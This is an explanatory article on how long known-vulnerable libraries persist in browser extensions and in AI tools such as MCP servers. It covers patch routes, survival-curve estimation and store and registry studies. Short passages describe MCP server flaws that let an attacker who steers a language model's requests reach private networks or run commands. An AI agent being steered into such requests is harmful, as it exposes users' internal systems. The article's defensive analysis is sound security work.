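# How long vulnerable dependencies last in browser extensions and in AI tools, and what shortens their lifetimes

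## How a security fix travels from a library to a user

Most programs contain libraries, pieces of code that other people wrote and maintain. When someone finds a security flaw in a library, its maintainers can release a repaired version, but every program that already contains the old version stays exposed until somebody replaces that version. A vulnerable dependency is a library that another program uses in a version with a publicly known security flaw. The vulnerability lifetime of a given copy runs from the day the flaw becomes public until that copy is fixed, removed or no longer used. Researchers have measured how slowly such flaws disappear from browser extension stores. Software built around AI models also uses third-party libraries, and it delivers them to users in several ways.

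### One flaw and two tools

Readability.js is a small JavaScript library from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that extracts the article from a web page and leaves out the menus and advertisements. It also shortens page titles, for example from "Storm hits coast - Daily News" to "Storm hits coast", using a regular expression, a pattern that the JavaScript engine matches against text. On a long line with no separator, the old pattern made the engine read to the end of the line, back up one character at a time looking for a dash or a bar, fail, and start again from the second character, and so on. This takes about n²/2 steps for a line of n characters. The test case for the flaw had a first line of some 100,000 characters, which takes roughly five billion steps, during which the program hangs.

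A researcher using the name DayShift found the flaw in Joplin Web Clipper, a browser extension that saves web pages to the note-taking program Joplin and carries its own copy of Readability.js. The correspondence is public in Mozilla's bug report *ReDoS Vulnerability in Readability.js Due to Catastrophic Backtracking*. Joplin's developer replied that the issue belonged with Readability, so DayShift reported it to Mozilla. Mozilla's staff found that none of three browsers had trouble with the test string as a real page title, and that the demonstration relied on giving the library an artificial document. They judged that the flaw could at most hang one browser process, and paid no bounty. The engineer who took the bug warned that it was unlikely to be a high priority for him.

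He fixed it in Readability 0.6.0, released on 3 March 2025 according to Mozilla's *Changelog*. DayShift confirmed the fix and then asked several times about a CVE number, the common identifier for a publicly known flaw. Mozilla agreed to issue one because other people's software might use the library. The advisory, a public notice of a flaw and the versions it affects, is dated 26 March in GitLab's *CVE-2025-2792* (2025).

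This flaw is minor, but it is a useful example because most of the fix's route is public and two steps had already depended on one person's persistence. If DayShift had stopped at Joplin's reply, Mozilla might not have heard of the problem. If Mozilla had released the fix in 0.6.0 without an advisory, scanners that compare version numbers against published advisories would have had nothing to match.

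The third step is adoption by the maintainer of each program that uses the library. Joplin keeps Readability.js as a file among the clipper's own scripts, so someone has to replace that file to apply the fix. The fix came in a minor release, 0.6.0, and according to Mozilla's changelog, a minor release may also change what the library returns for a given page. Snyk's *@mozilla/readability vulnerabilities* lists no smaller release between 0.5.0, of December 2023, and 0.6.0. Other programs install the library through npm, the main registry (public catalogue) of JavaScript packages. If a program specifies "^0.5.0", the usual npm notation, npm can install later 0.5 releases but not 0.6.0, so the program doesn't get the fix until someone edits that line. The time between the release of a fixed version and its adoption by a dependent program is called the patch lag.

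A fix adopted in an extension's source code doesn't reach users until the maintainer publishes a new release. In July 2026 the Chrome Web Store still listed version 3.1.1 of Joplin's clipper, which was last updated on 15 August 2024 and had 90,000 users. In June 2025 the newest Firefox release in Mozilla's *Joplin Web Clipper version history* was from April 2023. Both packages predate Readability 0.6.0, so they cannot contain it. Chrome checks for new versions and replaces the installed copy automatically, but until the maintainer publishes one, a worried user can only uninstall the extension.

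The Fetch server, an AI tool that lets a language model retrieve a web page as plain text, also uses Readability.js. Anthropic's *mcp-server-fetch 2025.4.7* (2025) lists ReadabiliPy as a dependency, a Python package from the Alan Turing Institute that wraps the JavaScript library. Readability.js is therefore a transitive dependency, which the Fetch server uses only because another of its dependencies needs it, so a fix also has to pass through ReadabiliPy's maintainers.

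It is hard to tell from outside which copy of Readability.js a user has. The Fetch server accepts ReadabiliPy 0.2.0 or any later version, so an old installation still meets its requirement. The documentation in The Alan Turing Institute's *readabilipy 0.3.0* (2024) advises users to reinstall the package to update Readability.js. The version of Readability.js on a machine therefore depends on when someone last installed the package and what the installer fetched, and the release dates of the two Python packages are not enough to determine it.

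### Extensions, MCP servers, skills and model-serving libraries

Browser extensions add functions to a browser, such as blocking advertisements or checking grammar. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) describes them as zipped bundles of web files with a manifest that lists the extension's components and permissions. Developers submit the bundle to a store, the largest of which is Google's, and the store's owner reviews it before publication. Under Manifest V3, the current format for Chrome extensions, the package must contain everything the extension needs.

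MCP servers, such as the Fetch server, are programs that offer tools to AI applications through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The AI application runs a client for each server, and the language model selects which tools to call and when. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, argue that a server is in effect a dependency of the application, although no package manager governs how the application declares it. The chat application NextChat, for example, reads a configuration file that gives the command for starting each server. The way that command is written can determine whether the user gets a particular version or the current one.

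An agent skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an AI agent loads to do a particular task. Its central file, SKILL.md, holds a short block of metadata followed by instructions in plain prose. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that skills have no standard way to declare dependencies. A required package may appear in the metadata, in an installation command inside a script, or only in a sentence telling the agent what it needs.

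A model-serving library is software that runs a trained model and answers requests to it. Examples include vLLM, which operators typically run on servers with many users, and Ollama, which people often run on their own computers. Such a library can have its own flaws, and it also depends on many other packages for numerical work, networking and graphics processors. An application built on it inherits its flaws and its dependencies.

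### Three ways a library reaches a user

Bundling means shipping a copy of a library inside the product, so that only a new release of the product can replace it. Joplin Web Clipper bundles its libraries, and so does a Docker image, which packs a program together with the files it needs to run. A user who downloads the same release a year later gets the same library, so the product's maintainer controls when a security fix reaches users.

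Under launch-time resolution, an installer chooses and downloads library versions when someone starts the tool or rebuilds its environment. Pkg Stats' *server-moz-readability* describes a second MCP server that uses Readability.js and starts with npx, which fetches a package from npm and runs it. In principle, a fixed library can reach the user this way without a new release of the tool, provided the tool's version ranges allow it. But launchers also keep caches, so restarting the tool does not guarantee that it will choose versions again. Pinning and lock files deliberately prevent version changes. Pinning names one exact version to install, while a lock file records the exact version, often with a cryptographic hash, of every direct and transitive dependency. Both protect the user from unexpected changes, but they also keep a flawed version in place until somebody updates the pin or lock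 file.

The third possibility is that the tool runs on someone else's server and the user connects to it. The operator then decides when to install the fix. One redeployment repairs the tool for every user at once, but until then they all remain exposed. Users and researchers usually cannot see which library versions the server uses.

A tool may be distributed by more than one of these routes. Anthropic's instructions for the Fetch server recommend uvx, a launcher that does for Python packages roughly what npx does for JavaScript ones, and also cover Docker and installation with pip, Python's package installer. The Docker image bundles the libraries, while a pip installation keeps them as they were on the day of installation until the user upgrades them. The Fetch server therefore has no single patch lag, and a study of the published package alone would miss differences between people running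 the same release.

### Measuring a lifetime

The lifetime of a vulnerable copy is the sum of the delays along the route:

lifetime = (fixed release − disclosure) + (adoption − fixed release) + (publication − adoption) + (installation − publication)

The first term can be negative. For Readability.js it is −23 days, because the fix preceded the advisory. For Joplin, the next two terms together had reached about sixteen months by July 2026, and the store listing alone cannot show how much each contributed. A study of source repositories alone measures the patch lag but misses the delay before publication, which a study of store packages includes. Choosing the starting date also takes some judgement. A Mozilla employee noticed that DayShift's demonstration code was already public while the bug report was still private, and counting from the code's release would give a longer lifetime.

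A survival curve, S(t), shows the share of initially vulnerable items that are still vulnerable after time t. If researchers can follow every item for the same period, they can calculate this share by counting. Hsu and colleagues did something similar for extensions in general. They followed the extensions added in each month of 2021 for twelve months and counted how many the store still listed. Counting is harder when flaws become public at different times and the study ends on one date, because some tools are still vulnerable when observation stops. For those tools, researchers know only that the vulnerability's lifetime is longer than the time observed. Statisticians call such cases censored.

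The Kaplan-Meier estimator counts each tool for as long as it is under observation, including tools that are still vulnerable when observation ends. At each time tᵢ when some lifetimes end, let nᵢ be the number of tools still vulnerable and under observation just before tᵢ, and dᵢ the number whose lifetimes end at tᵢ. Then S(t), the estimated probability that a tool is still vulnerable after time t, is the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all such times up to t.

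Suppose there are ten vulnerable tools. Maintainers fix three, two disappear from the registry, and five are still vulnerable when observation ends. The table gives the full history, with months counted from each flaw's disclosure.

| Month | Event | Under observation just before | S(t) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one fixed | 10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | one fixed | 9 | 0.80 |
| 3 | observation of one ends, still vulnerable | 8 | 0.80 |
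| 4 | one removed | 7 | 0.69 |
| 5 | observation of one ends, still vulnerable | 6 | 0.69 |
| 6 | one fixed | 5 | 0.55 |
| 8 | observation of one ends, still vulnerable | 4 | 0.55 |
| 9 | one removed | 3 | 0.37 |
| 12 | observation of two ends, still vulnerable | 2 | 0.37 |

The median lifetime is nine months, the first point at which the curve falls to one half or below. Averaging only the five finished cases gives 4.4 months, which is too low because slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished. The nine-month estimate assumes that tools whose observation ends early are as likely to be fixed over time as the others. If maintainers have recently become faster, the curve mixes older flaws with recent ones that are fixed sooner and supply most of the short observations.

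Analysts also have to decide how to count tools that are removed from a registry. Here removal ends a lifetime, as in the definition above, although copies people have already installed may remain. Fixes and removals can instead be counted separately. In this example, the same arithmetic then gives 34% fixed, 30% removed and 37% still vulnerable after a year (figures are rounded). Nearly half of the curve's fall to 0.37 came from removals, so the curve alone can make maintainers look more responsive than they were.

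### Why a snapshot can flatter a young ecosystem

A survival curve requires repeated observation, and much of the time researchers have only a snapshot, the share of tools that are vulnerable on one day. The two are connected. In a steady state,

stock = arrival rate × mean lifetime

where the stock is the number of vulnerable tools at any moment, and an arrival is a tool becoming vulnerable, either because someone discloses a flaw in a library it already uses or because someone publishes it with a library already known to be flawed. (In the latter case the relevant time starts at publication.) Ten arrivals a month with a mean lifetime of twelve months give a stock of 120. So do forty arrivals a month with a mean lifetime of three months. The snapshots are identical, and maintainers in the second ecosystem clear flaws four times as fast.

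How long the tools in the snapshot have been vulnerable so far also doesn't tell us the average lifetime, because tools that take longer to fix are more likely to appear in the snapshot. If half of all vulnerable tools stay vulnerable for one month and half for 23 months, the mean is 12 months, but 23 of every 24 tools in the snapshot will be slow ones.

The formula also fails while an ecosystem is new, because the number of vulnerable tools has not yet reached a steady level. If ten vulnerable tools appear each month and each stays vulnerable for exactly twelve months, there are 30 after three months. There would also be 30 if nobody ever fixed anything. The counts differ only after the first year, when the count with fixes levels off at 120 and the count without them keeps growing.

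Rapid growth hides the problem further because new tools dilute the old ones. Suppose a registry doubles in size every three months, and each tool starts with clean libraries, acquires a known flaw at six months old and never gets a fix. Only a quarter of the tools are more than six months old, so 25% are vulnerable in every snapshot while the doubling lasts. If new publications then stopped, the share would reach 100% within six months, even if everyone maintained their tools as before.

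## How long vulnerable libraries last in browser extension stores

Developers have to publish a new release to replace a bundled library, and Hsu and colleagues measured how often developers publish releases in the Chrome Web Store. Google does not archive extensions that have left the store, so the researchers used ChromeStats, an archive that has crawled the store daily since 5 July 2020.

On 14 February 2023 the store held 124,094 extensions. Developers had never updated 73,865 of them, or 59.5%. The median extension received no updates in its first year, and the mean was 0.16 updates. More than 40,000 had gone over four years without a change.

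The store is less neglected for the average user than this suggests. Some of the never-updated extensions were new: developers added about 2,700 a month, so up to a quarter of the listings may have been less than a year old. Some developers also publish a second extension instead of updating the first, which leaves the old one in the store. The neglected extensions averaged 1,974 users, against 30,708 for the rest, so by my arithmetic they account for only about 9% of all installations. Hsu and colleagues add that an extension may be finished and need no further changes, though this defence is weaker if the extension contains a library, because someone may discover a flaw in the library later.

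### Updated extensions with old libraries

Hsu and colleagues then scanned the extensions with Retire.js, an open-source tool that recognises versions of JavaScript libraries with known flaws. It flagged 39,093 extensions, 31.5% of the store, from 32,144 developers. The most common flawed library was jQuery, which is used to manipulate web pages, with flawed versions in 41,290 extensions, followed by jQuery UI in 9,632. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit these copies.

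Recently updated extensions were not much less likely to have a flagged library than old ones. Among extensions last updated in each year from 2017 to 2023, the share with a flagged library stayed between 19.5% and 24.6%. Of those updated in 2022 or later, 8,236 had one, or 21%. This suggests that developers don't usually update their libraries when they publish a release, so a recently updated extension can still contain a flaw that the library's maintainers fixed years ago.

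Hsu and colleagues' figures contain two discrepancies that they don't explain. The count for jQuery alone is higher than the count of extensions with any flagged library, which is impossible if both cover the same extensions. The yearly shares are also too low to average 31.5%, and give a store-wide figure below 28% even on generous assumptions about how many old extensions there were. I would therefore estimate that between a fifth and a third of the extensions in the store contain a flagged library, and put more weight on the flat pattern across years than on the 31.5% figure.

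Guan (2025), in *An Empirical Study of JavaScript Inclusion Security Issues in Chrome Extensions*, found vulnerable library versions in a lower share of extensions, 21.88% of 36,324. The data are older than those of Hsu and colleagues. Guan collected the extensions at the end of 2018 and followed 18,890 of them from August 2021 to February 2022. Guan also used a different method, loading each extension's pages in Chrome and calling the functions that return libraries' version numbers. This works only for libraries that have always had such a function, so Guan checked ten. About half of the extensions used at least one of the ten, and roughly 44% of those had a vulnerable version.

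The number of libraries checked cannot explain much of the gap. Retire.js flagged 87 libraries and Guan looked for ten, but jQuery is on both lists, and Hsu and colleagues found vulnerable jQuery in about as many extensions as all 87 libraries together. The scan dates probably matter more. As people disclose new flaws, more old versions count as vulnerable, so an unchanged package can pass one scan and fail a later one. Guan's method also misses scripts that a page loads briefly and then removes. Part of the gap may come from the 31.5% itself, since 21.88% falls inside the range that Hsu and colleagues report for most years. Guan's counts also need some caution, because the abstract gives 350,784 script inclusions and the body gives 723,798.

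Guan also measured the time from each jQuery version's release to the date of data collection and to the extension's last update. Most of these lags exceeded 1,000 days. They measure the library's age rather than the patch lag, since a three-year-old copy of jQuery may have had a known flaw for most of that time or for only a month. As in the later scan, recent updates did not help, and popular extensions with the newest releases tended to contain older copies of jQuery. Popular extensions also load more scripts, which gives them more chances to include an old one.

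Two of Guan's observations suggest why developers might not update jQuery. First, they usually had the latest patch release within a minor version, which suggests that they accept small fixes more readily than releases that may change how the library behaves. The fix for Readability.js came in a release of the latter kind. Second, 715 extensions contained several versions of jQuery, mostly because another library needed a particular one. Replacing the main copy in these extensions leaves the others in place.

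### A template that kept supplying old libraries

Some extensions contain a vulnerable library from the start. Extensionizr, an open-source project last updated in 2017, generates the starting files for a Chrome extension and can add jQuery or AngularJS, a framework for building web interfaces. It offers only jQuery 2.0.0 and AngularJS 1.0.6, both of which have known vulnerabilities.

Hsu and colleagues identified extensions built with the Extensionizr template by collecting web addresses from code comments, where the generator leaves its own. Developers created 816 extensions with it between 2020 and 2023, years after the project's last update. About 66% of the Extensionizr extensions still had the default jQuery, and 80% still had the default AngularJS. Hsu and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,000 extensions use the template, with or without the old libraries. Across the whole store,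 1,871 extensions contained jQuery 2.0.0, so the template probably accounts for a third or more of them.

Fixing the template would prevent new cases but would not fix existing extensions, because the generator copies the files once and keeps no connection to the extensions it produced. Developers may not know which version their extensions contain. In *Security vulnerabilities of browser extensions in the Chrome Web Store* (Koltermann, 2024), Aurore Fass, one of the three researchers, says the problem with reused code is that nobody maintains it.

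### Following extensions with flaws of their own

Both library scans looked at extensions at a single point in time, so neither measured how long developers took to replace a library after its flaw became public. The available figures on how flaws decline over time are for flaws in code that the extension's own developer wrote, not in libraries.

Fass and three colleagues built DoubleX, a scanner that looks for paths by which a message from a web page or another extension can reach one of the browser's powerful functions. *On the Security and Privacy Risks of Browser Extensions* (Fass, 2026) describes a typical case, an extension with more than 4,000 users. Any web page could send it a message, which one part of the extension forwarded to another part that ran it as code. No library maintainer can fix this kind of flaw, because it is in the extension's own code. When the flaw is in a library,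 someone else has usually written the fix already, and the developer has to replace a file and check that everything still works. The figures below are not library lifetimes, and the two kinds of flaw could disappear at quite different speeds.

The researchers ran DoubleX on the store in June 2020 and March 2021 and checked its reports by hand. Hsu and colleagues later used ChromeStats to follow the extensions from the second scan until February 2023.

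| | Found in June 2020 | Found in March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable extensions | 193 | 184 |
| Time until follow-up | 9 months | 23 months |
| No longer in the store | 30 (16%) | 68 (37%) |
| Fixed | 3 (2%) | 0 to 38 |
| Still listed and vulnerable | 160 (83%) | 78 to 116 (42% to 63%) |

Hsu and colleagues call the first interval a year, but the two scans were nine months apart. In that time, developers updated about half of the 160 surviving extensions without removing the flaw, while three developers removed it.

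The last column gives a range because Hsu and colleagues did not scan the extensions again at the second follow-up. They checked only whether each extension was still listed and whether it had received any update. Of the 116 still listed, 78 had received no update, so they must still have been vulnerable. These 78 had over 450,000 active users. The other 38 had received at least one update, which may or may not have fixed the flaw. Between 78 and 116 of the 184 extensions, or 42% to 63%, were therefore still vulnerable. In their abstract, Hsu and colleagues write that "half" were, which is within this range, but they do not show how they calculated it.

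The earlier period suggests that the true share was nearer the top of the range. If updates after March 2021 had repaired flaws as rarely as earlier updates did, all but one or two of the 38 would have remained vulnerable. But some of these developers may have been moving to Manifest V3, which prohibits some of the dangerous techniques.

Hsu and colleagues also describe the 23 months as "2 years after disclosure", but the period runs from the scan, not from disclosure. Fass and her colleagues reported 48 extensions, concentrating on those that any website or other extension could attack. They told the developers or, where they had no contact details, Google. For most of the 184, there is no sign that the developer had heard of the problem. Even among the 48 reported extensions, only five had a fix by July 2021, and 45 were still in the store.

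The two groups cannot be joined into one survival curve, with 83% after nine months and 42% some time later, because they are largely the same extensions and the survivors would be counted twice. The 184 found in 2021 consist of the 160 survivors from 2020 and 24 others, of which 19 were new to the store and five had become vulnerable through later changes. Multiplying the two percentages would also be wrong, because nobody has published separate results for the 160 and the 24. The published totals show only that between 28% and 60% of the original 193 were still vulnerable after 32 months. The low end, 54 extensions, assumes that all 24 others were among the 78 unchanged extensions. The high end, 116, assumes that none of the 24 was among the 116 extensions still listed and that all 116 were still vulnerable.

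Like any snapshot, both groups contain too many long-lasting flaws, so the curve for all flaws of this kind, short-lived ones included, would fall faster at the start than these figures do.

Most of the vulnerable libraries known to have disappeared from the store did so because the extension containing them left. In both periods, vulnerable extensions left at about 2% a month. Over the first nine months, the store lost 21% of all its extensions but only 16% of the vulnerable ones, so having a flaw does not seem to have made extensions leave sooner. New extensions leave even faster, with only about 60% of those added during 2021 remaining after a year.

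It is usually impossible to tell why a particular extension left the store. In *Two Heads are Better Than One*, Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026) examined 216,299 removals from the Chrome store and found no published reason for 72% of them, so either the developer or Google could have been responsible. Some removals are temporary, and on some days hundreds of extensions vanished and returned shortly afterwards. The 68 missing extensions were counted on one date, so some may have come back since.

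### What developers and Google say

In *I have no idea how to make it safer*, Agarwal, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 21 extension developers between July and November 2024. The developers complained that they had little incentive to maintain an extension after publishing it. Maintenance takes time and sometimes money for servers, and few extensions earn anything. The developers also found the stores' review process opaque and inconsistent, with error messages that were hard to understand and nobody to ask about them.

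One developer avoided the review by publishing an update only once a year. Between updates, the extension fetched changed code from the developer's website, which breaks the store's rules. The developer had once lost users and business when the store removed the extension by mistake over Christmas. For a library bundled in an extension like this, the wait for the next release alone could add as much as a year to a flaw's lifetime.

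These reasons could plausibly explain old libraries too, but that is an inference. The interviewers set programming tasks about storing addresses and changing a website's security settings, and did not study how developers choose library versions. They also invited only developers who had published or updated an extension since January 2020, which excluded those who had abandoned their extensions before then and who account for many of the oldest packages in the store.

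Google published *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* on its blog on 20 June 2024, shortly after the research by Hsu and colleagues had attracted press coverage. Computing's *Google underplaying risk of compromised extensions to Chrome* presents the post as a response to the research. In the post, Google's security team says that every extension goes through an automated review and then a human one before publication, and that monitoring continues afterwards. The team also reports that less than 1% of installations from the store in 2024 included malware.

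That may well be true, but the figure covers malicious code and doesn't address the findings about maintenance. An old copy of jQuery is usually an honest developer's oversight. The post does not mention library versions or extensions without updates. It lists the warnings on Chrome's extensions page, which cover suspected malware, policy violations, extensions from outside the store, missing privacy information and extensions unpublished by their developer. A user whose extension contains a library with a known flaw would see none of these warnings.

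The warning about unpublished extensions also shows that a copy can stay in the browser after its listing is gone. Chrome disables installed copies when Google's team finds that an extension poses a severe risk, but in other cases the user may have to act. Some of the 68 extensions that left the store before February 2023 may therefore have stayed on people's computers, still vulnerable, and the counts in this section would not include them.

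### Larger stores and other browsers

The Chrome store has grown a great deal since these measurements. Chaudhry and colleagues reported nearly 200,000 extensions in December 2025, and Fass reported about 250,000 in June 2026, with almost two billion active users. Fass still used the data from 2020 to 2023 for the share of extensions that have never received an update.

At least a third of the extensions listed in December 2025 must be newer than the February 2023 scan, and the real share is larger because many older extensions are no longer listed. Because of these new extensions, another scan could find a smaller proportion with outdated libraries even if developers had not changed their habits. It could also find a larger proportion if many of the new extensions started from old templates or if researchers had since disclosed flaws in popular library versions. A repeat of the scan would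 have to compare extensions of the same age to separate these effects.

All the library figures above come from Chrome. In December 2025, the Firefox store had fewer than 57,000 extensions and Microsoft's Edge store fewer than 28,000. Developers can offer much the same code in all three stores, so the same outdated libraries probably appear in each, but fixes may arrive at different times. One developer interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues said that Mozilla lets an update go out at once and may review it up to six months later, while Google reviews first. Firefox users should therefore get fixes sooner, if the developer publishes them there. But the newest Firefox release of Joplin's web clipper was sixteen months older than the newest Chrome one.

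Malicious extensions can stay in one store long after another removes them. Chaudhry and colleagues matched extensions across the Chrome and Edge stores and found 11 malicious ones, with almost 134,000 users, that Google had removed and Microsoft had not. These had stayed on Edge for an average of 551 days after their removal from Chrome, and some had received updates during that time. The researchers ran Retire.js on the matched extensions only to strip out libraries before comparing the remaining code, so the study does not show how long vulnerable libraries last. Outdated libraries attract less attention from store owners than malware does, so there is little reason to expect the stores to coordinate better over them.

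## How MCP servers are maintained, abandoned and repaired

Outdated libraries stay in browser extensions because developers rarely publish new releases and usually don't update the libraries when they do. The official MCP registry, which lists servers and their published versions, is the best place to see whether server authors do better.

### Registry records and code changes

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the whole registry in August 2026, which held 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records. Each record has a date and a description of the server, and usually names the package to install or the address to connect to. Of these servers, 8,900 (41%) had more than one published version. The other 59% had only one, almost the same as the share of Chrome extensions that had never been updated when Hsu and colleagues counted them in 2023 (59.5%).

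The match is a coincidence. The oldest record in the registry dated from September 2025, so no server had been listed for more than about eleven months, whereas at least three quarters of the Chrome extensions were over a year old. For a fairer comparison, extensions received an average of 0.16 updates in their first year, so at most 16% of them can have received any in that time. Of the MCP servers, 41% had a second version in less than a year.

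Version records also don't always match code changes. An author can change the source code, release a new package on npm or redeploy a hosted server without adding a record to the registry. An author can also add a record just to reword the description, and one server had 1,159 records. Extension developers must submit every update for store review, so a second version of an extension probably represents more work than a second registry record.

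Source code repositories give a more direct view of maintenance. Kraishan fetched 13,051 of them from GitHub, and the median repository had last changed 16 days before the census. Most of the servers with a single version record therefore cannot have been abandoned for long. But the 16 days partly reflect how young the servers are, because a server published two weeks earlier and never touched again also counts as recently changed. The last change may also have been as minor as a corrected spelling in the documentation.

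The median also leaves out repositories that Kraishan could not fetch. Of the 17,190 servers that named a GitHub repository, 2,548 (15%) gave an address that did not resolve. Some of these addresses may have been wrong from the start, and some owners may have deleted their repositories or made them private. Someone who installed such a server earlier may still have a working copy but no obvious place to report a flaw or look for a fix.

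### Archiving, age and popularity

Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers for patterns that suggest eight kinds of weakness. The scanner did not compare library versions with published advisories, so the results cover weaknesses in the servers' own code, not in their dependencies. It reported at least one serious weakness in 11.1% of the servers, mostly settings that open a server to the network without authentication. Corrected for false alarms, the estimate is about 7.6%.

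Servers in archived repositories had 1.52 times the odds of a serious finding compared with other servers of the same size, age and popularity. Applied to the overall rate of 11%, that gives a share of about 16%. The 95% confidence interval is 1.05 to 2.21, so the real difference could be very small. Weaknesses may remain because nobody is working on the project any more, or the developers who gave up may have been less careful to begin with. A single census cannot separate these explanations.

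Servers whose repositories had changed in the previous 180 days had serious findings about as often as other servers. Half the repositories had changed within 16 days, so the inactive group was probably small, and the estimate is imprecise. Still, the result resembles the one from the Chrome store, where recently updated extensions had outdated libraries almost as often as neglected ones. Older repositories had more findings, even after Kraishan adjusted for size.

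Popularity is not much use as a guide either. Kraishan found practically no correlation between a server's findings and its GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. With size and age held equal, the odds of a serious finding would be about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But popular servers tend to be larger, and larger servers have more findings, so the two effects largely cancel out. The median server had one star.

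Frequent publishing can even be a bad sign. Among the servers with several versions, 51% had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. In 41%, at least one change was silent, meaning the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or the destination behind them changed. Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan attributes both to loosely run projects, which seems reasonable. The census totals imply about 51,000 pairs of consecutive versions, but Kraishan compared only 37,160 and doesn't explain the difference, so the true share of servers that changed could be somewhat higher.

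### Busy young projects

An earlier study, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), gathered 1,899 open-source servers in March 2025 and analysed the better-known ones, the 583 with at least ten stars. The median project received 5.5 commits (recorded changes to the code) a week, compared with 2.5 for open-source projects in general. Users' bug reports and requests stayed open for a median of 5.6 days, compared with 4.0 days for general projects and 25 days for machine-learning projects.

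Hasan and colleagues read these figures as signs of healthy development, which they are, but most of these projects were only months old. The median server had about 36 commits, less than seven weeks' work at 5.5 a week, while the general projects had a median of 608. Authors tend to change a new program often because much of it is unfinished. Hasan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which over 20% of open-source projects became inactive within a year and nearly half within four years. No MCP server had existed long enough to show whether its author would still be maintaining it when a library needed replacing.

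The median server had 925 lines of code, so replacing a library should be fairly easy. But it had two contributors, and only 42% of the projects used continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests a program after each change. In the others, an author who installs a new library version probably has to check by hand that everything still works.

MCP servers may take more effort to update than their size implies. Hasan and colleagues checked the servers' source code with SonarQube, a program that searches for mistakes and bad structure. In 66% of the servers, it found at least one serious "code smell", a structure that makes code difficult to understand or change, most often a function with too many nested branches and conditions. It found serious bugs in 14.4%. The study did not measure how long updates took.

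SonarQube found security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers, and Hasan and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding that 40% of npm packages depend on code with known vulnerabilities. The comparison may make MCP servers look much safer than they are, because SonarQube examined the servers' own code, while the npm figure covers flaws in the libraries that packages use. A server with no flaws in its own code could still have vulnerable dependencies.

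### Counting abandoned servers

People also find MCP servers through unofficial marketplaces, where the listings are much messier. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 16,950 server entries from six marketplaces between July and September 2025. They kept 8,060 and rejected 52.4%, though the paper elsewhere gives the rejected share as 50.9%. In MCP Market, the second largest of the six, only 26.4% of the entries passed.

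Guo and colleagues describe the rejected entries as abandoned, placeholders or otherwise of little value. They counted a project as abandoned if its last change was more than twelve months old. In September 2025, MCP had been public for less than ten months, so hardly any project that started as an MCP server could have met that rule. The rejected half must therefore consist mainly of empty repositories, unmodified copies of other projects and entries without working code. These inflate the marketplaces' totals, but few of them could have been in use with a vulnerable library. The study came too early to measure how many working servers their authors later stopped maintaining.

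*Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 41.6% of the servers it confirmed on the open internet in one measurement were gone in the next, about 72 hours later. The paper attributes this to developers who publish servers as casually as weekend projects. Some of the missing servers may have moved to another address or gone offline temporarily. Hundreds of Chrome extensions similarly left the store on some days and soon returned. A study that follows vulnerable servers of this kind would have to count repairs and disappearances separately.

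### How maintainers respond to reported flaws

Activity figures don't measure how maintainers respond when they learn of a security problem. Shi, Fu and colleagues studied 53 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 45 open-source servers in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026). They took 35 from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of CVE entries, as of February 2026, and the other 18 from issues filed in the repositories of 100 popular servers.

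These flaws are also in the servers' own code. In 27 of the 53 cases, an attacker could make the server run commands of their choosing. In another nine, an attacker could reach files outside the folder the server was supposed to use. Most of the flaws occur because the server passes a value supplied by the language model, such as a file name or a web address, to a sensitive operation without checking it properly.

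| Maintainers' response | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed with high priority | 33 | 62% |
| Fixed with low priority | 8 | 15% |
| Replied but did not fix | 9 | 17% |
| Did not reply | 3 | 6% |

The 41 repairs came on average 37.3 days after the first public report. The 12 unfixed flaws had been public for 92.3 days on average when data collection ended. Their full lifetimes are unknown, so the average for the repaired flaws alone underestimates how long flaws last.

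Shi and colleagues do not publish the individual times, so a full survival curve is not possible. A rough estimate divides the total time that all the flaws were open by the number of repairs:

(41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3) / 41 ≈ 64 days

This assumes that an open flaw is equally likely to be repaired on any day. A flaw that its maintainer has ignored for three months is probably less likely to be repaired the next day than a new one, so the true average may be well above 64 days. Four of the 41 repaired flaws remained exploitable, and excluding those repairs would raise the average further.

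One of the flaws was in Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages and documents to Markdown, a simple text format. An attacker who could influence the language model's requests could make the server fetch pages from private networks. A contributor added a check that allowed only ordinary web addresses and rejected private ones. The flaw would count as closed in a list of repaired flaws, but a user commented that the check was minimal and could be bypassed in all the ways that worked against the upstream project it relied on.

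Even so, the maintainers of these MCP servers fixed 41 of the 53 flaws, whereas only five of the 48 extensions that Fass and her colleagues had reported to developers had a fix by July 2021. Part of the gap probably comes from how Shi and colleagues found their cases, because maintainers often publish an advisory once they have a fix, and popular projects have more people watching their issues. The median server in Kraishan's study has one star and may never get a report.

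Nine of the 12 maintainers who left flaws unfixed had replied, so lack of contact explains only a few of these cases. The amount of work may be one reason some went no further. The average repair changed 204 lines in 3.3 files, which is large compared with the 925 lines of the median server in the study by Hasan and colleagues, although a few large commits could have raised the average. Replacing a vulnerable library usually takes less work. The repair times run only until the fix enters the source code, so users wait longer than these figures suggest.

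### The same flaw in five organisations' servers

The flaw in Markdownify is a server-side request forgery, in which an MCP server fetches a web address from an AI agent without checking where it leads. Anyone who can steer the agent can then use the server to reach internal systems closed to outsiders.

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports that Google, JPMorgan, the governments of France and the Indonesian city of Tangerang, and Weaviate, which makes a database for AI applications, each repaired a flaw of this type. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found all five. In May he had argued that the way people build MCP servers encourages the mistake, and predicted that teams with no shared code would make it independently.

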